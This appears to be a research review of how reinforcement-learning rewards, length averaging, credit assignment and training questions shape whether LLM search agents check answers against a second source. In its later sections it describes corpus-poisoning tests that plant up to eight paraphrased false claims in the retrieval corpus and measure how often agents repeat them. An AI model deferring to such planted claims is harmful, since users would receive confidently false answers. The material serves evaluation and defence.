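GRPO as first published also averages the update over the tokens in each response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that each token in a response of length $|o_i|$ has weight $A_i/|o_i|$. Short correct responses are therefore reinforced more per token than long correct ones, and long wrong responses are penalized less per token than short wrong ones.

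Suppose in the group of five, the model writes 150 tokens in a one-search rollout and 300 in a rollout with a check. After the first search in each rollout, the model writes a marker that opens either an answer or another search.

| Decision after the first search | Advantage | Advantage divided by length, × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, and be right | +0.82 | +5.4 |
| Search again, and be right | +0.82 | +2.7 |
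| Search again, and be wrong | −1.22 | −4.1 |

The averaging gives short rollouts more weight, so it reinforces the early answer twice as strongly as the check that ended equally well. If the early answer had been wrong, its penalty would also have been twice that of a wrong answer after a check.

These effects cancel when stopping and checking are equally accurate. Let $m$ be the average accuracy in the group, and let stopping be right with probability $p_s$ and produce rollouts of length $L_s$. Ignoring the standard deviation, the average push on stopping is $(p_s - m)/L_s$. The same formula applies to checking, using its own accuracy and length. If both accuracies equal $m$, both pushes are zero whatever the lengths. In this simple model, length averaging can speed up a shift towards stopping on questions where early answers do better, but it can't create a preference for stopping when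 the two are equally accurate.

The documented symptom also differs from early stopping, because responses get longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO on mathematics problems with Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, responses kept growing even after reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO kept wrong responses much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias and also finds that training on wrong responses contributes significantly to longer outputs.

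Search-agent recipes differ in whether they average this way. *RE-Searcher* (2025) and Jayadas and colleagues both write their GRPO objective without division by length. *MaskSearch* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant that gives equal weight to all tokens across all responses, as *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains. However, the code may differ from the written formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source implementations of PPO, whose formula has no division by length, and found that all five divided by it. One was verl, the library that Liu and colleagues later used to train their search agents, but this doesn't show which averaging their runs applied. Length normalisation is still being studied, for example in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026).

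### Three rewards and a token limit

Jayadas and colleagues ran a rare test in which only the reward changed. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue using GRPO with a group size of five. The three rewards were exact match, token-F1, and token-F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. None included a term for length or number of searches. They trained with each reward three times, using different random seeds. Compute limits stopped these three runs at 180, 230 and about 310 steps, so only one run per reward covered a full epoch (one pass through the training questions).

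| Measure | Exact match | Token-F1 | Token-F1 with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per rollout in the full-epoch run, start to end | 6.5 to 6.2 | 6.6 to 3.4 | 6.5 to 4.3 |
| Rollouts that hit the token limit in that run, start to end | 62% to 36% | 63% to 1% | 63% to 1% |
| Aborted rollouts on held-out multi-hop questions, all seeds | 22.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Exact match of completed rollouts with two searches, all seeds | 38.6% | 37.8% | 34.1% |
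| Average exact match on seven benchmarks, best checkpoint by step 180 | 27.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% |

The agents trained on exact match had the lowest overall accuracy, even on exact match itself. If early stopping were the cause, they should have searched less than the others and given worse answers when they finished. Instead, in the full-epoch run they ended with nearly as many tool calls as they began with. On the held-out multi-hop questions, their completed two-search rollouts were slightly more accurate than those of the other agents. Their main problem was that more than a fifth of their rollouts never produced a usable answer. (The comparison of completed rollouts is only descriptive, because each reward leaves a different selection of questions completed.)

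Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the limit of 8,192 tokens acted as a hidden length penalty. Shorter rollouts are less likely to be cut off, so they earn more reward on average even though the reward doesn't depend on length. At the start of the full-epoch runs, more than 60% of rollouts hit the limit, far above the 5% cut-off risk assumed in the payoff calculation.

The proposal would also explain why the rewards diverged. Under token-F1, an agent that finishes with a partly right answer scores higher than one that runs out of tokens, but exact match scores the two the same because it rewards only exactly right answers. All three rewards shortened the rollouts early in training, but only the two token-F1 rewards kept them short. At the end of the three exact-match runs, 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% of rollouts still hit the token limit, compared with about 1% under the token-F1 rewards.

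The evidence for the proposal is correlational:

- In every run, the share of rollouts that hit the limit and the share without a valid answer had a correlation of +0.98 to +0.99. This shows that the limit was the usual reason for a missing answer, but not that it caused agents to search less.
- Under the token-F1 rewards, the average training reward fell as the share of rollouts at the limit rose, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.52. Rewards rise and cut-offs fall as training proceeds, so some correlation would appear even if neither caused the other.
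- Under exact match, the same correlation was −0.50, −0.38 and −0.20 across the three seeds. The proposal predicts a weaker relation than under token-F1, but only the full-epoch run shows it clearly.

Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3.5 may have favoured concise tool use before they trained it, and they ran no control to separate this from the effect of the token limit. Training the same agent under several limits would test that effect more directly.

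Jayadas and colleagues attribute the low accuracy under exact match to groups whose rollouts all score the same, which provide no training signal. Early in training, only about 4.5% of rollouts matched exactly. If rollouts matched independently at that rate, 79% of groups of five would contain no match, and the share would be higher if matches were concentrated on the easier questions. Token-F1 would still give many of those rollouts different scores because it credits partial overlap. The exact-match runs had the smallest updates at every seed, which is consistent with this explanation, but Jayadas and colleagues did not record the spread of scores within groups.

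The ranking is uncertain. When Jayadas and colleagues compared checkpoints up to step 180, exact match came last at all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last all three times with probability 1/27. But with further training, one exact-match run reached 31.8% and overtook the run with the format floor. Jayadas and colleagues also picked the best checkpoints using the same questions on which they reported results. They cite a study by Xu and colleagues (2026) of models with at least 3 billion parameters, in which plain token-F1 did worse than exact match because the agent stopped giving final answers.

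The drop from 6.6 to 3.4 tool calls is therefore weak evidence about corroboration, because an agent that makes 3.4 calls may still be looking up every hop of a MuSiQue question. In seven of the nine runs, checkpoints with more tool calls tended to have higher held-out accuracy. The agents mainly learned to finish before the limit.

### Checks that the starting model rarely makes

The small model began with more than six tool calls per rollout, so training had plenty of shorter rollouts to select from. Useful checks, however, may never appear in a rollout. Reinforcement learning only adjusts the probability of what the model writes, so it can't reward a check that the model never makes.

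Rare checks are hardly better. Suppose a model checks a candidate answer in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts. An epoch in the study by Jayadas and colleagues has about 20,000 questions with five rollouts each, so it would include about 100 checks. If 90% of the candidates are already right and a check repairs 48% of the wrong ones, as in the earlier example, about five checks would turn a wrong answer into a right one. Their effect would be hard to distinguish from chance differences among the roughly 100,000 other rollouts.

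Yang and colleagues faced this problem because their starting models rarely searched past the planted pages. With eight planted pages, the untrained model retrieved the passage that settled the question in 7.1% of rollouts. A run trained with their reward, but without first learning from examples of careful searching, raised this only slightly, to 9.4%. Training on the examples alone, without reinforcement learning, raised it to 21.0%. Their full method, which starts from the examples and then applies reinforcement learning, reached 25.8%.

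The single run without examples does not show that reinforcement learning can never increase this kind of searching. An agent trained by exact match on the same questions reached the passage in 15.9% of rollouts. The starting model's habits limit how much training can select for, but the questions and reward also affect what it selects.

### Credit for individual searches

If uniform credit discourages useful searches, one remedy is to assign credit to each search separately. Wu and colleagues do this for failed rollouts by reducing the penalty on each search according to the share of its documents that successful rollouts on the same question also retrieved. A failed rollout that found the Hearst article would be penalized less for that search if another rollout had found the article and answered correctly. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.70 token-F1 over seven benchmarks, compared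 with 49.15 under the Search-R1 recipe. They also rebalanced positive and negative advantages to prevent the training collapse that occurred under the Search-R1 recipe, so the gain can't be attributed to the reduced penalties alone.

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how credit is divided within successful rollouts. In its method, CW-GRPO, a separate language model judges whether each search found new, relevant information and whether the agent's reasoning was sound. A search counts as contributing only if it passes both tests. The contributing searches share the credit for all the searches in the rollout, while the answer keeps its ordinary advantage.

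Suppose the successful rollout with a check in the group of five found the right year in its first search and only confirmed it in the second. Standard GRPO gives both searches +0.82. CW-GRPO gives the first +1.63 and the second 0, because the judge is instructed to give no credit for information the agent already has, even when it is relevant. Failed rollouts keep uniform credit, so a confirming search in one of them still gets −1.22. CW-GRPO can therefore penalize a search that only confirms but never reward it, which gives the agent less incentive to corroborate than standard GRPO does.

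Wang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They do not single out individual searches for blame in failed rollouts, because a query that looks redundant may be verifying ambiguous evidence, and blaming it could suppress legitimate checks. In successful rollouts, their judge gave zero credit to 13.84% of the searches. On a 400-question test chosen for difficulty, CW-GRPO raised exact match from 29.88% to 31.38% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 21.00% to 22.31% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. These gains are small for a test of that size, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the trained agents confirmed their answers less often.

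Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, tie the credit for a search to its effect on the answer. After each search, the model being trained must answer the question from what it has found so far, and the usual reward scores that answer. If the score after search $t$ is $\gamma_t$, the search earns

$$0.5\,(\gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1}).$$

In the Flannery question, under exact match, OASES gives a search a reward of 0.5 for changing the answer from 1890 to 1887, and the search keeps that reward even if the agent later answers wrongly. A search that replaces a right answer with a wrong one loses 0.5. A search that confirms 1887 gets no reward, because the score was already 1.

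Trained with PPO instead of GRPO, OASES averaged 50.02 token-F1 and 37.46% exact match over five benchmarks, 4.08 and 3.25 points above the strongest competing method. The rewards for individual searches account for only part of that gain. Removing them lowered token-F1 by 1.82 points on HotpotQA and 3.11 on MuSiQue. OASES also trains the model to give the intermediate answers, and this mattered at least as much. When Zhang and colleagues kept the search rewards but had a fixed model supply the intermediate answers, HotpotQA performance was worse than with neither feature, even when the fixed model was GPT-4o.

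Liu and colleagues adjust credit more gently. When the final answer is wrong, their method slightly reduces the blame on searches that found a page with the right answer. It also slightly reduces the credit for a correct answer when the agent ignored retrievable evidence. No adjustment changes an advantage by more than 10%. Average exact match for the 3-billion-parameter agent rose from 37.4% to 43.1%, and the share of correct answers that appeared in a retrieved passage rose from 76.9% to 93.4%.

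However, their method labels every search after the first page containing the answer as redundant. In a successful rollout, such a search loses up to 1% of its credit, even if it consults an independent source. The loss is tiny, but it penalizes corroboration. The improved support figure doesn't measure this, because an answer counts as supported if just one page contains it.

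## When the training questions make a second source worth finding

Whether an answer-match reward favours stopping depends on how often the agent's first candidate answer is right, which depends mostly on the training questions and the corpus. So two teams can use the same reward and algorithm and still train agents that stop at different points.

### Questions that the first page settles

Stopping early works best when the agent answers short factual questions from a clean encyclopedia. Each question has one stored answer, usually from one marked passage, and few other pages repeat a false answer. If the search tool returns that passage, the first plausible answer is nearly always right, and a second source can only repeat it.

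Zheng and colleagues took a quarter of their 80,000 training questions from two sets of this kind, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The rest came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several pages. Even these multi-hop questions need little searching. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) puts them at one or two rounds of tool use. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allows two to five retrieval steps for most questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and Natural Questions, and describes the evidence as clear and densely cross-linked. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a comparison of ways to train search agents, reports averages of roughly 1.4 to 3.0 search turns across five question sets.

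None of these figures measures how often a single passage is enough. One search returns several passages, so an agent that answers a two-hop question after one search may have read both facts, or read one and guessed the other.

*Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the search agent ASearcher, provides better evidence on how often a model can answer from memory. In its test, two models answered questions without any tools, and a third model graded the answers.

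| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B, no search | QwQ-32B, no search | ASearcher 7B, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.8% | 75.8% | 79.3% |
| HotpotQA | 30.9% | 40.2% | 67.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.4% | 35.4% | 77.6% |
| Bamboogle | 42.4% | 61.6% | 60.0% |
| MuSiQue | 11.0% | 16.1% | 32.6% |

These scores include lucky guesses. Even so, on Bamboogle the larger model did slightly better from memory than the trained 7-billion-parameter agent did by searching Wikipedia.

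Zheng and colleagues tried to remove questions that their model could answer from memory. They sampled ten answers to each question without search and dropped the question if any contained the right answer. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time would have about a 65% chance of being dropped. The filter keeps the agent from learning that it needn't search, but it doesn't teach the agent to check its answers. When an agent remembers an answer, its first search already checks that answer, because the passage could contradict it. For most of the remaining questions, the agent gets its candidate answer from the first page it reads and hasn't yet checked it against anything else.

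They also removed subjective questions and time-sensitive ones, such as who currently runs Apple. This is sensible because subjective questions have more than one answer and stored answers to time-sensitive ones go out of date. But web pages also disagree on these questions, and a newer page can correct an older one. Without them, the first page an agent reads looks more reliable in training than it would on the live web.

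Some questions reward a guess. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, give the example "Who developed the CPU?". An agent that confidently answers "John von Neumann" gets full marks under exact match. GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer because the information mentioned both von Neumann and J. Presper Eckert and didn't identify a single developer. If an agent already has von Neumann as its answer, reading further can only lower its score, because it gets 0 if it switches to Eckert or concludes that nobody developed the CPU alone.

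Shao and colleagues removed such questions from their test sets, along with questions that agents answered correctly without searching. That makes the evaluation fairer, but it doesn't change what the agents learned from any similar questions in training.

### Questions built from obscured constraints

A harder kind of question describes its answer through several vague clues. One example in *WebSailor* asks for a piece of music closely associated with a South American capital. The other clues are that its lyricist received a local civic honour in the early 21st century and its composer trained at an arts institution in western Colombia. Many songs fit the first clue, so an agent that submits the first one it finds will usually be wrong.

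Some invented numbers show how much this changes the value of a check. Suppose 20 songs fit the first two clues and only one fits the third as well. The agent needs two searches to list the 20 songs and one more to test each song against the third clue. If it tests $k$ songs and guesses among the rest when none of them fits, its chance of a match is

$$\frac{k+1}{20}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 19.$$

An agent that answers with the first song has an expected score of 0.05, and each further test adds another 0.05. Even a perfect check of a candidate that is already 97% likely to be right could add only 0.03. With a limit of 10 tool calls, the agent can run eight tests and expect a score of 0.45, while 21 calls are enough to be certain. A hard question therefore makes checking worthwhile, but the tool-call limit caps how much the agent can gain from it.

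Gao and colleagues made such questions out of simple ones. A language-model agent rewrote each seed question repeatedly, applying one of two operations each time. Injection replaces a name with facts about it, so that "Michael P. Hein" becomes the first County Executive of Ulster County, New York. Fuzzing makes a detail vaguer, so that "1934" becomes "the early 1930s" and the Catskill Mountain Railroad becomes "a historic mountain railway". They discarded every question that QwQ-32B could answer without tools. They kept 25,624 questions from 14,107 seeds, with an average of 4.27 injections and 2.10 fuzzes each.

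Li, Zhang and Yin start from a rare entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They collect web pages about it, extract related entities, and keep expanding from randomly chosen entities until they have a network of linked facts. Then they pick part of the network, write a question about it, and make the dates, names and quantities vaguer. *OpenSeeker* (2026) describes a method that first picks a hidden chain of facts, then writes a question that an agent can only solve by following the chain.

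The *WebSailor* questions are much harder than ordinary training questions. With browsing tools, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 47.3% of them correctly, compared with 90.2% of the questions used to train WebDancer, an earlier agent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.9% and 84.4%. The models' first candidate answers were presumably right even less often than their final ones. Many correct solutions to the *WebSailor* questions took more than five tool calls and some took more than twenty, whereas more than half of those to the WebDancer questions took two and almost none took more than ten.

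Another approach is to select questions by trial. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, describes running the untrained search agent eight times on each question and keeping only the questions it solved one, two or three times. The filter helped cut 36,614 candidate questions to about 2,200. An agent that keeps behaving as it did before training will fail most attempts at these questions but succeed often enough for the reward to show what worked.

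Vague clues also make the reward less reliable. Li, Zhang and Yin found by manual inspection that some of their questions may have more than one valid answer. They guarantee only that the stored answer fits the clues, so an agent could check every clue, find a different answer that fits, and score 0. The stored answer to the music question is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which suggests that some stored answers may be wrong. Gao and colleagues tested for rival answers, but only among the wrong answers that QwQ-32B had produced without tools, so their test would miss any rival that the model had not produced.

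### Separating hard questions from loose limits

Developers who use harder questions usually raise the limit on tool use as well, so longer searches could come from either change.

| Agent | Limit per rollout | Tool use during training |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' agent | 10 tool calls | Rose on questions of every length, and was still rising on four-hop questions after 34 updates |
| ASearcher, 7B and 14B | 32 turns | Rose to as many as 6 search queries |
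| ASearcher, QwQ-32B | 128 turns | Rose from an average of 1.67 tool calls to more than 20 |
| WebSailor, 32B | 30 tool calls | Stayed high after training on examples; rose without them, but stayed much lower |

The averages for the largest ASearcher agent come from Papernotes' *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, a third-party summary of the later conference version of the ASearcher paper. Gao and colleagues themselves report that the longest rollouts reached about 40 tool calls by update 200, with peaks of 70, and in their abstract they mention rollouts of more than 100 turns.

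The team trained this agent in two stages. The first mixed easy and hard questions, and the second kept only questions that take at least five tool calls to solve. According to Papernotes, the team also reran the second stage with one change at a time, starting each run from the end of the first stage and training for 200 updates. The two benchmarks in the comparison, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, require many-step searches.

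| Second stage of training | Tool calls in training | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score after the first stage) | – | 52.8 | 42.1 |
| Hard questions, limit of 128 | 26.59 | 58.7 | 51.1 |
| Hard questions, limit of 10 | 3.48 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
| First-stage mix, limit of 128 | 5.40 | 51.6 | 43.0 |
| Questions from another project (AFM), limit of 128 | 4.12 | 50.9 | 39.9 |

The tool-call column overstates how much the agents' habits differ. It counts calls on the training questions, and any agent would make fewer calls on an easier mix. A limit of 10 also lowers the count by itself. The benchmark scores are a better guide because every agent faced the same questions. Only training on hard questions with a loose limit improved on the first stage. More training on the original mix made little difference, and training on hard questions under the tight limit left the agent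 slightly worse. Each benchmark has only about 100 questions, though, so the gains over the first stage amount to about six and nine questions, averaged over four attempts.

The agent with the tight limit used far fewer calls than it was allowed. A plausible explanation is the hidden length penalty that Jayadas and colleagues proposed for token limits. On a question that needs more than ten calls, a rollout can score only by stopping early and guessing. Papernotes doesn't report how often rollouts were cut off, so this explanation is a conjecture.

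Even the fully trained agent sometimes seems to stop too soon. When Gao and colleagues forced it to take a minimum number of turns, its average accuracy on three hard benchmarks rose as they raised the minimum.

The *WebSailor* experiments show that hard questions alone don't reliably produce long searches. Li, Zhang and Yin trained two 32-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning, one of which had first been trained on about 2,000 successful rollouts, each with more than five tool calls. The model without this earlier training used tools steadily more over time, but still much less than the other, and it ended with lower accuracy, especially on BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. It might have caught up with more training, since the reinforcement learning lasted only 50 updates.

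An agent can also learn to make long searches from examples alone, without reinforcement learning. The agent in *OpenResearcher* learned by imitating a larger model's rollouts on questions that often took dozens of tool calls. It scored 26.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 12.0% for the largest WebSailor model and 5.2% for ASearcher. Li, Jiang and colleagues then varied which rollouts the agent imitated. It reached 54.8% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed corpus, after training on rollouts with right answers, and 55.1% after training on rollouts with wrong answers. So the agent could learn to search well even from rollouts that an answer-match reward would have scored 0.

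The corpus mattered much more. Li, Jiang and colleagues had supplemented a collection of 15 million web documents with pages containing the evidence for each answer. When they left those pages out, the larger model still answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, down from 56.9%. It retrieved a marked evidence page in under 2% of cases, so it must have relied on other pages, memory or guesses. Many of these rollouts ended with a right answer but were poor examples of how to find evidence, and the agent that imitated them scored only 6.4% on BrowseComp-Plus.

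These rollouts also give reason not to assume that a long search is a careful one. With the evidence pages in place, successful rollouts averaged 38.4 tool calls and failed ones 71.7. Harder questions probably cause both more searching and more failures, so the gap doesn't show that longer searches cause failure. Raising the turn limit improved accuracy, but the gains began to level off at around 100 turns.

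### Checking a clue and checking a source

Hard questions clearly reward checking a candidate answer against the remaining clues, and such a check can be full corroboration. For example, if the agent has a song in mind and looks up where its composer trained, the result could rule the song out.

Once a candidate fits all the clues, though, the agent earns no extra reward for confirming it further, just as with easy questions. A question built from a chain of ten facts therefore gives the agent a reason to find all ten, but not to find a second source for any of them.

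Questions that depend on a long chain of facts give errors more chances to make the final answer wrong. If an agent takes each of ten facts from a page that is right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 74% of the time. A second source for a doubtful fact could then prevent a wrong answer, so the reward would encourage the agent to look for one.

With synthetic questions, however, the reward depends on whether the page agrees with the source used to write the question. Gao and colleagues' question-writing agent keeps a list of supporting facts from sources such as Wikipedia. If one of those facts is wrong, a search agent that reads the same page is still rewarded, but one that finds a better source may not be.

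An answer-match reward encourages agents to find a second source only if some first sources are wrong and the stored answer follows the better ones. Papernotes describes a natural example, the number of gold medals China won at the 2012 Olympics. The count at the time was 38, and it rose to 39 about a decade later after doping disqualifications in a walking event. An agent that finds an old page and stops will answer 38. If the stored answer is 39, that agent needs a more recent source to get the reward, even though the question is short and has no hidden clues. A training set with many such questions could teach agents to check sources without any change to the reward.

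Several teams report that their agents learned to cross-check without a reward for it, but the evidence is anecdotal. Zheng and colleagues report that cross-validation emerged in training, citing the single printed rollout described earlier. They also say that responses grew longer, partly because of double-checking, but they don't count the checks.

Gao and colleagues show a rollout in which ASearcher finds the right answer, "Mice", to a GAIA question and then uses more turns to confirm it. They also count words and find that reflective ones such as "however" and "wait" became more common during training. "Doc" and "mention" increased in the second stage, which suggests that the agent referred more often to what it had read. But an agent can write "wait" without looking anything up, or mention a document without checking a claim against a second one.

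In *WebSailor*, Li, Zhang and Yin report that their agent often made several tool calls on simple questions, in many cases to check an initial finding against different sources. They had trained it only on hard questions, so it may have carried over a habit learned there to questions where the extra search added no reward. They give no figures, and the habit may instead have come from the successful rollouts the agent imitated before reinforcement learning. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) counts verification calls separately from exploration, but as part of a reward for individual steps, so its counts can't show what a reward for the final answer alone would teach.

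## What agents do when the first plausible answer is false

Researchers test whether an agent checks the first plausible answer by planting a false one where the agent is likely to find it first. They leave the true evidence in the collection and see which answer the agent gives.

### Up to eight copies of a false claim

The Flannery question is one of 1,114 multi-hop questions that Yang and colleagues took from the development sets of HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each question, they identified the primary evidence, the Wikipedia passage that states the answer. A language model then wrote two versions of a short, unsupported claim, one with the right answer and one with a plausible wrong answer. The researchers added one, three or eight paraphrased copies of a claim to the usual 21 million passages. The agents received three passages per query and could search at most four times.

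The true and false copies differed only in the answer. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could barely tell them apart, scoring between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. So an agent couldn't rely on style to spot a false claim and had to compare it with the article.

Deference is the share of questions an agent answered correctly on the clean corpus for which it then switched to the planted answer. The main audit covered four agents: Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which were not trained to search by reinforcement learning, and Search-R1, which was trained from the 7-billion-parameter model. Deference ranged from 29% to 48% with one copy of the false claim and from 58% to 66% with eight. Larger models didn't defer less. With eight copies, deference was 61% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 63% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

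Search-R1 also searched less when the corpus contained copies, averaging about 1.9 searches per question with eight copies, whether the copied claim was true or false, compared with 2.49 on the clean corpus. It tended to stop once a passage stated an answer. This helped when the claim was true. Accuracy across the four agents rose from 17–26% on the clean corpus to 48–57% with true copies, but fell to 5–9% with eight false ones.

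Whether following repeated claims improves an agent's score depends on how often those claims are true. Yang and colleagues also ran the same questions under a somewhat different protocol to compare many agents. (The figures differ by a few points from those of the main audit, so the two sets shouldn't be mixed.) In this comparison, Search-R1 answered 56% of the questions correctly with eight true copies and 7% with eight false ones. EchoSpec, which they had trained to look past copies, answered 44% and 17% correctly. Search-R1 therefore scores about 12 points higher than EchoSpec when the copies are true and about 10 points lower when they are false, so its exact-match score is higher overall if more than about 44% of repeated claims are true. Most claims that many web pages repeat are probably true, so an answer-match reward could favour the agent that false copies mislead more often.

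### How much of the deference comes from training

In the main audit, Search-R1 deferred four to five points more than its starting model at every number of copies. Yang and colleagues also trained the same starting model with the Search-R1 recipe on their own multi-hop questions. With eight copies, deference was between 63% and 69% across two such runs, up from 61% before training. Most of the deference was therefore present before the agent received any answer-match reward for searching.

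There are two reasons to be cautious about the extra four to five points. The untrained model answered only about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly on the clean corpus, and Search-R1 about 300, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size. The two sets of questions also differ, because Search-R1 had learned to answer about 100 more. If it answers those less reliably, its deference would rise even if it treated the old questions exactly as before.

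The prompts also differed, but this doesn't explain the gap. The untrained models could abstain, which doesn't count as deference, while Search-R1's own prompt didn't offer that option. When Search-R1 ran under a prompt that permitted abstention, its deference with eight copies was 66.0%, compared with 64.4% without the option.

The second evaluation gives a cleaner comparison because it includes three starting models before and after exact-match training on the same questions. Each row below is based on a single training run.

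| Starting model | Deference, 1 copy | Deference, 3 copies | Deference, 8 copies | Evidence reach, 8 copies | Accuracy, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7% to 42.7% | 67.0% to 69.4% | 62.5% to 71.5% | 5.1% to 11.6% | 2.8% to 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% to 35.2% | 57.2% to 59.5% | 58.8% to 67.7% | 7.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3% to 33.8% | 67.5% to 61.3% | 70.0% to 66.7% | 10.8% to 17.6% | 3.8% to 9.8% |

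With eight copies, deference rose by about nine points for both Qwen models and fell by about three for Llama. Three runs of the EchoSpec method with different random seeds varied by about 4.5 points on this measure, so the Qwen increases are probably real. But the Llama result shows that exact-match training doesn't always increase deference. With one copy, two of the three models deferred less after training.

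Training looks even better in the last two columns. After training, all three models reached the primary evidence more often and answered more questions correctly with eight false copies in the collection. An agent can improve on both measures and still defer more, because deference counts only the questions it answers correctly on the clean corpus, and training increases the number of those questions.

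Results were just as mixed for seven released agents that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. With one copy, their deference ranged from 33.3% for R1-Searcher to 53.0% for ZeroSearch, compared with 41.9% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Two of the seven deferred less than the untrained model. With eight copies, six deferred more than it did and one was level with it. The agents differ in training questions, algorithm and reward, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the differences in deference.

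The agent searched more after exact-match training than before it. Yang and colleagues measured this in the 7-billion-parameter model with a different retrieval model, BGE. Before training, the agent averaged 1.22 searches on the clean corpus and 1.10 with eight false copies. After training, it averaged 2.51 and 2.01. The false copies reduced searching more after training, but the trained agent still searched almost twice as much as the untrained one when the copies were present.

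### Finding the evidence and using it

How can an agent search more, find the evidence more often, and still defer more? It helps to split the questions by whether the agent reached the primary evidence. If $r$ is the share of rollouts that reached it, $\delta_1$ is deference in those rollouts, and $\delta_0$ is deference in the rest, then total deference is

$$d = r\,\delta_1 + (1-r)\,\delta_0.$$

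Yang and colleagues report all three quantities for the 7-billion-parameter model, using only questions that each agent answered correctly on the clean corpus. Reach is higher here than in the previous table, which counts all questions. The last row follows from the formula.

| | Untrained, 1 copy | Exact match, 1 copy | Untrained, 8 copies | Exact match, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the evidence | 52.6% | 72.0% | 20.1% | 31.2% |
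| Deferred after reaching it | 39.2% | 27.0% | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Deferred without reaching it | 52.2% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 81.9% |
| Deferred overall | 45% | 35% | 62% | 67% |

With one copy, training made the agent more reliable. It found the evidence in 72.0% of rollouts, up from 52.6%, and was less likely to defer once it had found it. These two gains outweighed the effect of deferring slightly more often when it missed the evidence.

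With eight copies, most rollouts missed the evidence, and training made the agent more likely to repeat the claim in those rollouts, raising deference from 69.7% to 81.9%. Total deference therefore rose from 62% to 67%, even though the agent reached the evidence more often. If only that reach rate had changed, total deference would have fallen to about 58%.

The collapse in abstention may account for part of that. An agent that no longer declines to answer will give whatever answer it has seen, and with eight copies that is usually the planted one. But this can't explain all of it, because a third agent, trained with a penalty for wrong answers, still abstained on about a third of the questions whose evidence had been deleted. With eight copies, it deferred on 84.5% of the questions where it missed the evidence, more than the exact-match agent. It evidently treated the copies as an answer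 and so saw no reason to abstain. Selection may also matter, because a better searcher misses the evidence mainly on questions where the copies are hardest to get past.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents fail at acquiring the evidence, not at weighing it. Across the three agents, deference after reaching the evidence was 25–34% with eight copies, no higher than the 27–39% with one. But the agents had to find the evidence themselves, so the questions on which they got past eight copies may be the ones where the true article is easiest to find and recognise. Making the agent search longer is a more direct test.

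### Making the agent search longer

Raising the search limit had almost no effect, because the agents rarely used the extra searches. When the limit rose from four to eight, Search-R1's average number of searches with eight false copies rose from 1.94 to 2.02. Yang and colleagues therefore also blocked answers until the agent had searched at least three times. In the runs below, the search tool never returned the same passage twice in one rollout.

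| Agent | Searches, 8 copies | Deference, 1 copy | Deference, 3 copies | Deference, 8 copies | Evidence reach, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, limit of 4 | not reported | 40.3% | 59.6% | 64.4% | 14.0% |
| Search-R1, limit of 8 | 2.03 | 44.0% | 58.5% | 67.4% | 14.1% |
| Search-R1, at least 3 searches | 3.18 | 20.2% | 36.0% | 55.5% | 29.5% |
| The same, with a prompt to verify | 3.19 | 18.9% | 35.7% | 58.7% | 28.1% |
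| EchoSpec, limit of 4 | 2.81 | 14.3% | 23.9% | 28.9% | 25.8% |

Forced searching helped a good deal when there were few copies, and halved deference when there was only one. This suggests that stopping early was much of the problem in the one-copy case. With eight copies, the agent still deferred on 55.5% of the questions, even though it averaged 3.18 searches. EchoSpec deferred about half as often with fewer searches.

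One reason is that an agent sees only nine passages if it runs three searches and each returns three new ones. If its queries stay close to the wording of the question, eight of the nine can be copies of the false claim. If there is only one copy, the second search has to return something else.

Search-R1 also wasted searches on the answer it had already found, as in the Tim Hanseroth example. To get past the copies, it had to search for the link between the two facts, such as Hearst in the Flannery question.

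An agent can also spend its extra searches on the wrong lead. On the unaltered Wikipedia collection, Yang and colleagues asked agents to name the company co-founded by the financier who owned Indian Mound Cottage. The owner was William Rockefeller, so the correct answer was Standard Oil. Search-R1 stopped after one search, which returned a passage about property financiers, and answered "American Realty Capital". Two other agents searched three times each and were also wrong. One took a businessman's name from an irrelevant passage and answered "Calvin Klein Inc.", and the other guessed "Guinness plc".

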